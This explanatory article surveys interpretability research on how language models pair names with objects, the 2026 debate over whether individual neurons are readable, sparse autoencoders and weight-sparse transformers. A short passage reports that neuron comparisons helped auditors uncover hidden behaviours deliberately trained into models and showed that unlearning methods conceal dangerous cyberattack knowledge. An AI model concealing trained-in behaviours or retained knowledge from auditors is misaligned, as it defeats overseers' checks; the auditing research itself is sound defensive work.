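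The vector can't have carried only the name Carla, because then the answer would still have been coffee. But each story had only two characters and two drinks.

### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and what they love. They used nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, and ten kinds of task. They found three mechanisms:

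- **Order-based** (they call it positional). The model works out that the question concerns, say, the second group, and retrieves the answer from the second group.
- **Content-based** (lexical). The model looks for the answer that carries the label "Ann".
- **Pointer-based** (reflexive). The model first retrieves a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

These models need the third because their attention only reaches backwards. When a model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't processed "tea" yet, so the vector at "Tim" can't carry "tea" as a label. When the model reaches "tea", it can store a pointer to Tim there. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can match "tea" in the question to the earlier "tea" and retrieve the pointer, which leads to Tim. "Who has the tea?" in the opening example works the same way, whereas "What does Ben have?" allows content-based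 retrieval.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which each one predicts a different answer:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's vector from the source run into the base run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the vector encodes "second in the list", the base run should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it encodes a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer should stay "tea".

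The answer "pie" could come from either a pointer or the finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the base prompt. The model did not say "cod", so the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they made the swap one layer later, the model did say "cod".

The researchers found further evidence by blocking attention. For questions that need the pointer, accuracy fell to 6% when the question word could not attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after it. For a question that allowed content-based retrieval, accuracy was still 90% when the question word could not attend to any of the listed words.

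### Longer lists

In lists of 20 groups, order-based retrieval dominated only for the first and last groups. In the middle, it explained about 20% of the answers. Many of the others matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one that order pointed to, which suggests that order gave only an approximate position there. Content and pointers were more precise, and the model often relied on them instead in the middle groups. Which of the two mattered more depended on whether the answer came late or early in its group.

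Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test in two models with lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups. Order became less reliable for the middle groups as the lists grew. The number of groups mattered more than the length of the text, since the trend remained when they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to equal length. But adding about 10,000 tokens of filler weakened content-based retrieval and nearly eliminated order information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

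The pattern may not apply to everything a model tracks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined CodeLlama-13B on descriptions of objects being put into boxes and taken out. Intervening on the signal that an object is present worked best near the start and end of the text, but intervening on the signal that an object was removed worked about equally well throughout.

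A researcher who tested only two or three pairs would see little of this. With two pairs, every pair is first or last, where order works best. The researcher could correctly find that order controls the answer, then wrongly conclude that the model generally pairs things this way.

Looking for only one mechanism causes a different error. Suppose the source prompt had the same list as the base prompt but asked about Joe instead of Tim. The order, content and pointer mechanisms would all predict "jam", so a perfect score would seem to confirm whichever one the researcher had in mind.

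### How well the combined account fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula. Let p, c and r be the groups that order, content and the pointer indicate. The score for the answer in group i is

score_i = w_pos N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex(c) [i = c] + w_ref(r) [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ_p that depends on p. The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the w's are adjustable weights. Order therefore supports the groups near p, while content and pointers each support exactly one group.

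They compared the formula's probabilities with those of the smallest Gemma 2 model on lists of 20 musicians, each paired with a style of music and an instrument. A score of 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Account | Asked for the person | Asked for the style | Asked for the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
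| Without content | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Order only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Order only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The person comes first in each group, so removing the pointer hurts most there. The instrument comes last, so removing content hurts most there.

The researchers describe exact order as the prevailing view, but it performs worse than treating all groups as equally likely. Much of that failure comes from assuming that the order is exact. Representing order as a bell curve performs far better, even without any other mechanism, so the older studies were wrong about how precise the order is as well as how many mechanisms there are.

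The 0.95 is based on probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The swaps also make the three signals conflict, which they normally don't. When the researchers made order agree with content or with the pointer, the model consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated.

### "Third in the list" as a vector

The network carries order, such as "third in the list", as a pattern of values that can move, so order is not a place code even though it is called "positional". In the experiment with the drinks, the last token held "the first drink" although it was far from the first drink in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers also kept working when the vectors that held them appeared to be elsewhere in the prompt.

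Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measured how many dimensions this pattern takes up. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in lettered boxes and studied the attention heads that find the right box. For each head, they averaged the products of query and key entries over boxes whose list position matched the question, then subtracted the same average for boxes that didn't match. The difference shows the directions along which query and key match in order. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and object identity nine or ten.

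Reserving one unit for each of the nine list positions would take about nine dimensions. This code has only two or three, so the positions have to share them, which makes it a value code. Swapping the order components of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping the identity components as well moved most of it. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

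Such a small space might also explain why order blurs. Suppose the list positions were spread evenly along half a circle. With three positions, neighbours would be 90 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0. With 20, they would be 9.5 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.99, and only the first and last would have a single neighbour. The real arrangement may differ, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the vectors for middle groups overlap more as lists grow.

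### The mix depends on how a model encodes position

All nine of those models use RoPE in every layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 22 models, including nine hybrids that encode position differently in different layers. Averaged over tasks, order was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 RoPE models, while either content or pointers was the most common in each of the nine hybrids. Some individual tasks did not follow this pattern. Order explained 46% of answers in Qwen 2.5 72B but 17% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

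Answers that fit none of the mechanisms averaged about 31% in the RoPE models and 21% in the hybrids. If many of these are near misses in position, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, the counts understate how much the two groups differ in their use of order.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same training settings. The first uses RoPE in every layer. In the second, half the layers can attend only to nearby tokens. The third is like the second but drops RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text. The table gives percentages, and the last three rows are accuracies or scores on retrieval from long texts.

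| | RoPE everywhere | RoPE, half the layers local | RoPE in local layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by order | 17.6 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Answers by content | 56.6 | 46.6 | 68.6 |
| Probe for list position | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Find one of four unrelated keys | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Same, when the keys share half their words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Return all the values stored under one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |

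The third model relies more on content, which fits its greater tendency to confuse similar keys, though it is good at collecting everything relevant. Order determined only a tenth of its answers, but a linear probe could read the list position from the model's vectors 83% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A probe can also find a pairing in a place the model never retrieves it from. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience. At the tokens describing one character, their probes could also read the previous character's trait. The two traits lay along largely separate directions, so a single token represented both characters without mixing them up.

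The model used the second copy to work out who came after whom and whether neighbours had conflicting traits. But for questions such as "What is the tall entity's name?", it used only the copy at the character's own tokens. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) likewise reports that models reread a pairing from its source when a question requires it, instead of keeping it in a lasting slot.

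This restriction causes problems when a sentence pairs one word with two others. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" is paired with both people. Bogdan and Lindsey found that open-weight models scored close to chance when asked who did what in such sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, so they may pair words in a way that none of these experiments has examined.

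## Single neurons in large models: the dispute of 2026

The order labels and identifiers that language models use to pair names with objects lie along directions that run through many units. Few researchers would have looked for them in single units, because most had believed since about 2020 that the individual neurons of large models were too muddled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that belief, published an essay arguing that it was mostly mistaken. If he is right, large models represent many concepts in individual neurons.

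The dispute is about neurons in the strict sense, which in a transformer are in the MLPs and not in the residual stream.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so an observer who sees it fire can't tell which of them is in the picture.

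Gao Yunyi (2026) writes in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that researchers once thought they could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Even fewer neurons seemed interpretable in language models. Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He also recalls that Anthropic researchers that year scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

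Polysemanticity could have several causes, but most researchers accepted superposition as the explanation. On this view, a network that has to represent more features than it has neurons stores unrelated features in the same neurons. This works because those features seldom occur together.

### Five features in two units

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022, in the paper that made the idea precise, that small networks really do this. Their toy model squeezes a list of features x into a smaller layer h and then tries to recover the list:

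h = W x

output = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Suppose there are five features, a drum, a fox, a lamp, a pear and a ship, and only two units. A place code could store two of them and would lose the other three. Training can find a better solution if the features are rare. It gives each feature an arrow from the centre of a regular pentagon to one of the corners, in the order listed. With arrows of length 1.20 and a bias b of −0.45 for each output, the network produces these results:

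| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Drum | Fox | Lamp | Pear | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | 1.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.37 | 1.14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drum and fox | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drum and lamp | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly because the bias and the ReLU remove the small false signals caused by the overlapping arrows. It makes errors when two features are active at once. In the last row, a drum and a lamp together come out as a faint fox. Unit 1 is positive for drums, foxes and ships, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

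If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 2% of inputs. The place code would fail on about 14% of inputs, those containing at least one of the three features it leaves out. If each feature were present on half of inputs, two or more would coincide on 81%. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on such common features represented the most important ones separately and dropped the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, describes a larger case in which a small network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

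The grouping is arbitrary because the pentagon would work just as well with the five features in another order. An observer therefore learns nothing about drums or foxes from seeing that they share a unit.

### A second network with a place for each feature

If superposition is the problem, an observer needs new coordinates with room for every feature. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It turns an activity vector h into a longer list f and then rebuilds h from it:

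f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i. The second term increases with every active entry, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from few active entries.

In the pentagon example, an autoencoder with five entries should learn the five arrows. It could rebuild the fox's vector from 1.62 units of drum and 1.62 of lamp, but the penalty would then be proportional to 3.24 instead of 1, so the fox gets its own entry. The autoencoder has turned a code with shared units into a place code, but the places are in the autoencoder, not in the network under study. It also can't undo a real collision. When a drum and a lamp occur together, the reconstruction with the smallest penalty is 0.62 units of fox.

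By 2024 Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract a large number of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and shown that strengthening or weakening them changed the model's output. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of steering a model's output towards a chosen concept and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

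Researchers also worried that the features depended on the size of the autoencoder. A single feature in a small autoencoder often seemed to split into several in a larger one, which casts doubt on whether the features belong to the network itself. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) partly address this worry in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features, and they show that larger autoencoders should then recover more of that set, starting with the features most common in the training data. Small and large autoencoders should therefore share many features, and a large enough one should contain both a broad feature and its narrower variants. They confirmed these predictions on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries. This makes it less likely that the features are accidents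 of the autoencoder's training, though a feature can be stable without the network using it.

### The V shape

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the premise behind these autoencoders. He and Chris Olah co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented the main early evidence for superposition, and he now thinks they misread that evidence.

In the new account, neuron 55 detects a V shape, and Gao describes the method behind this finding. The older method gradually adjusts an artificial image until it excites the neuron as much as possible. Because InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, these images pick up whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron responds to. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at the inputs that push its activation furthest in the negative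 direction. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

The fireboat makes this explanation more convincing, because nobody would have predicted a fireboat from either "cat" or "car". Without it, the explanation would be weaker, since it is easy to find something that two groups of pictures have in common after seeing both.

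The example in *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. His team traced the signals and cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as cars often do. He knows of no other published circuit with the pattern superposition was supposed to produce.

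He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the last layer, where almost no neurons had made sense before, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller models had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger models had neurons for particular kinds. He didn't see neurons in the small models start to combine unrelated things.

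In his harshest test, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no bypass, so all information had to pass through those ten neurons. They were still interpretable, and one of them replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This counts against the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, in which a shortage of neurons is enough to cause arbitrary packing. It is weaker evidence against the toy model's version, in which packing helps only if features are rare. Curves are common in photographs, so that version might not predict much packing in an early layer full of curve detectors.

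### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata accepts that some neurons respond to more than one category. He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things during training, each related to something it already detected. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao gives an example from vision, a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli.

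Flowers and broccoli would share a neuron under superposition because they rarely occur together, and under recursive generalization because a series of sensible steps leads from one to the other. A few loose associations can connect almost any two things, so the final list of responses isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Watching the neuron during training can, in principle, settle the question, and Cammarata reports that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

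The distinction matters less to someone who wants to know what the network has detected in a particular image. A neuron that fires for both flowers and broccoli is ambiguous however it came to do so. Knowing how it developed helps an observer guess what else might activate it, but it doesn't show which of the two the neuron is responding to in that image.

### What counts as one job

The figure that drew the most attention concerns Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Neurons in such models have two sides, which Cammarata calls poles. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x, after passing one of them through SiLU:

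a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, and the neuron's activity is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If g · x is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the activity stays near zero for both values of u · x. Strong positive and strong negative activity can therefore occur on quite different inputs.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The 90% figure would be lower if he counted whole neurons instead of poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one for each pole.

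He acknowledged that the number depends heavily on his choices, mainly on how weak a response has to be before he ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds faintly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds faintly to MAGA hats and people around him, so both look less specific if the faint responses are included. His tool also made mistakes that understated how specific neurons are. It classified some of the *Titanic* neuron's activity as unrelated because it used only the earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. He called the audit preliminary and kept the number mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

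The 2023 figures and the 2026 figure therefore measure different things. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed, and nobody has applied both definitions to the same neurons.

### Pruning and describing neurons

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP in such a model is split into many groups of neurons called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token.

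They first asked how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they set the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. This suggests that an observer can ignore most faint activity, which descriptions of neurons tend to cover only vaguely. But as Bushnaq argued about SAEs, a small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability, so the 2.9% rise may be more harmful than it sounds.

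This result fits earlier work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement.

Tigges and colleagues then looked for each neuron's separate functions. They traced which earlier neurons drove it each time it activated and which later ones used its output, rather than sorting the texts that activate it by topic. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

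This method could find tidy groups in almost anything, so it needs a control. Random directions in the same layer are a natural choice because they have no special role in the network. If they had equally few modes, the result would not show that neuron axes are special. Tigges and colleagues included a set of random directions as baselines for this part of their work.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

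- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of what could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

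The simulation is the most demanding of these, because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the network. The 95% is easier to reach than it may seem, because random text rarely mentions Colorado. The test therefore doesn't show whether the neuron responds to Colorado or to the whole American West. The judge also raises many false alarms for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one of a thousand ordinary passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. The judge would then flag about 50 passages in which the neuron doesn't fire and about one in which it does.

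### What a neuron writes

All of these descriptions start from what makes a neuron fire, but a neuron that fires also adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. The input determines only how much of w the neuron adds or subtracts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted each neuron by its output w, which they read using the J-lens. Elie explains this method in *J-space, open models* as follows. A researcher nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the last layer changes. Averaging over many texts gives a matrix J, the typical influence of that layer on the last one. If U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for words, then U J w shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely.

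One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatic description of them doesn't mention what they have in common.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers an old worry that each layer might use its own code.

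The low figure is good evidence that w seldom mixes unrelated concepts, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity on the input side. When the John neuron fires, an observer can predict its effect but can't tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible without looking at the other active neurons.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a different problem with reading a vector as one concept. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how much of it he added. He also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these vectors, and nobody has shown that neurons' output vectors behave the same way. He replies to such objections that vectors found in other ways aren't obviously more natural. Researchers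 can test a neuron's output vector by adding different amounts of it and seeing whether its effect changes in kind.

### Fewer by share, more by number

Goodfire's pruning figure came from one model. A group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). They measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit.

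In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number of neurons in a model grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose sharply.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
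| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At 20 words per neuron, describing the largest Gemma 3 model's activity on one token would take 5.7 million words. This length doesn't make the neurons less meaningful, and most questions about a model concern only a few of them, as the 100 neurons for verb agreement suggest. Part of the rise may also come from the limit. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount and a stricter test.

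The model that Goodfire used has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the rule that had kept 7.8% of neurons kept about 18% of the active ones. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens from computer code, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialize in code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means clustering made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hadn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

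### Which texts a description has to cover

All these estimates also depend on the texts researchers feed to the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters more than usual in interpretability, because people want to understand networks partly to predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on typical text might fail. The post suggests trying several kinds of text, including random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

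The history of neuron 55 supports this objection. Its early description was wrong partly because cats and dogs were so common in the training photographs. The V-shape account was better because Cammarata tested it on a wider range of inputs, but testing it on a still wider range might show that it needs revising too.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful without any new training. This practical test avoids some of the arguments over definitions. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a given purpose based on the passages that activate them most strongly, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings.

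These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained methods did. This is a better result than SAEs achieved in the 2025 comparison, although the two studies ran different tests.

The weaker result for detection makes sense if a concept is spread over several neurons. A trained classifier can combine them with suitable weights, while a hand-picked neuron or small group misses the rest. Steering needs only one vector that pushes in the right direction, even if others would also work.

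Neurons were also useful for comparing two versions of a model. When a company trains an existing model further, the neurons stay in the same places, so an auditor can check each one for changes. These comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods in the study, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, seem to hide that knowledge instead.

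### Readable neurons and the structure of a network

Even if Cammarata's estimate holds up and most neurons in most models have one describable job, an observer may not be able to read a network's structure from those neurons.

The V-shape neuron became readable when Cammarata stopped treating it as a detector of cats and cars, but it can't tell a cat from a car. The network has to recognize a cat from a combination of features such as V shapes, fur and eyes, all of which other things share. So the features are place-coded, while the cat's identity is a value code, a pattern across those features. Similarly, Olah's network has one unit for red and one for square, both perfectly clear, but no unit for a red square. Readable neurons are therefore compatible with Hinton's view of identity as a shared pattern, and conflict only with his expectation that single neurons would be hard to understand.

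Facts are spread out in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer about a fact. Most of those neurons stood for something connected with the fact, so they call facts distributed but still readable. An observer can see from the active neurons which concepts the model is using, but not how those concepts combine. If neurons for Ann, Ben, pie and tea are all active, the observer still can't tell who has the pie. In the experiments on pairing, that information was in the residual stream and in the matches that attention makes, neither of which consists of neurons.

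Some of the criticism of the essay concerns this gap. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several researchers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly, and Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Goodfire and Anthropic have since published their measurements, which make the claim about single neurons much more than a hunch. The measurements do little to address Hilton's objection, which is about whole networks. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

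Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to develop SAEs, has moved away from trying to break networks down completely into parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives mostly practical reasons, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to detect reasoning that the models don't write down. The change therefore doesn't show whether neurons or autoencoders give the better parts.

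A readable unit may also have little to do with how a network works. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, showed this with networks built to recognize objects in images. They gave the networks views from different spots in a virtual environment and found many units that resembled the brain's spatial cells, including place cells and cells that respond to borders or head direction. Even untrained networks with random weights contained such units. The researchers could still decode position from the remaining units when they left these out.

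Someone who found only the place-like units could have described each one clearly and accurately, and might have concluded that those units store the network's map. The studies of language models provide stronger evidence because they measured how switching neurons off changed the output. Those tests show that the strongly active neurons matter as a group. They don't show that a particular neuron is indispensable for the concept in its description, and for facts it usually isn't.

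## Training a network so that functions have fixed places

A neuron with one clear function may still exchange signals with thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace how the network uses those signals. Some researchers have therefore tried to give each function its own small set of parts, either by limiting the connections during training or by building the network from separate modules. This extends place coding from identities to functions. If it worked, an observer could learn how a network closes a quotation mark by examining only the few parts that do it.

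Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the models' weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

### Holding weights at zero

After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights out of four and a step produces 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps 0.9 and −0.5. A weight that has been set to zero can return later if a single update makes it large enough to be among those kept. Training starts with no weights set to zero and gradually increases their number, usually over the first half of the run. At most points in the network, the models also keep only the strongest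 quarter of the activities, which is a much milder limit than the one on weights.

This differs from having few active neurons. The small sets of neurons that Arora and colleagues found in ordinary models still have dense connections.

Sparse weights also rule out most rotations of a layer's activity. If a layer's weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), two of the four are zero. Rotating the activity by 37 degrees and adjusting the weights to keep the output the same makes all four nonzero, with sizes of about 0.8 and 0.6. A network limited to two nonzero weights can't do this. The axes of the residual stream, which have no special status in an idealized transformer, therefore become special too. Training then favors keeping each concept on a few axes, though several concepts may still share one.

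### Closing a quotation mark

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, attention channels (single entries of a query, key or value) and points where a component reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

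To find the circuit, they gave every node a switch. A node that was off stayed at its average activity over the training data, whatever the input. Gradient descent adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

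1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention head, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The last token has a constant query, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Suppose the query is 4, the opening mark's key is 1, and nine other tokens have keys of 0. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) = 0.86. If the opening mark's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs 0.86 or −0.86. The sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

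The two neurons, the key and query channel, and the value channel together have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others also had other functions.

A circuit for closing lists led to a more demanding test. The model must choose between "]" and "]]", depending on whether the list is nested inside another. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The model should therefore close a long nested list as if it were flat.

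The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. The circuit predicted these errors, which the researchers hadn't used to find it, so they are stronger evidence than its success on the original task.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

At equal loss on the training data, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Part of this difference arises because circuit size was measured in edges, and nearly every possible connection in a dense model has a nonzero weight. Jacob Drori repeated the comparison on simple English stories but counted nodes instead, and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models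 had smaller circuits than the dense one.

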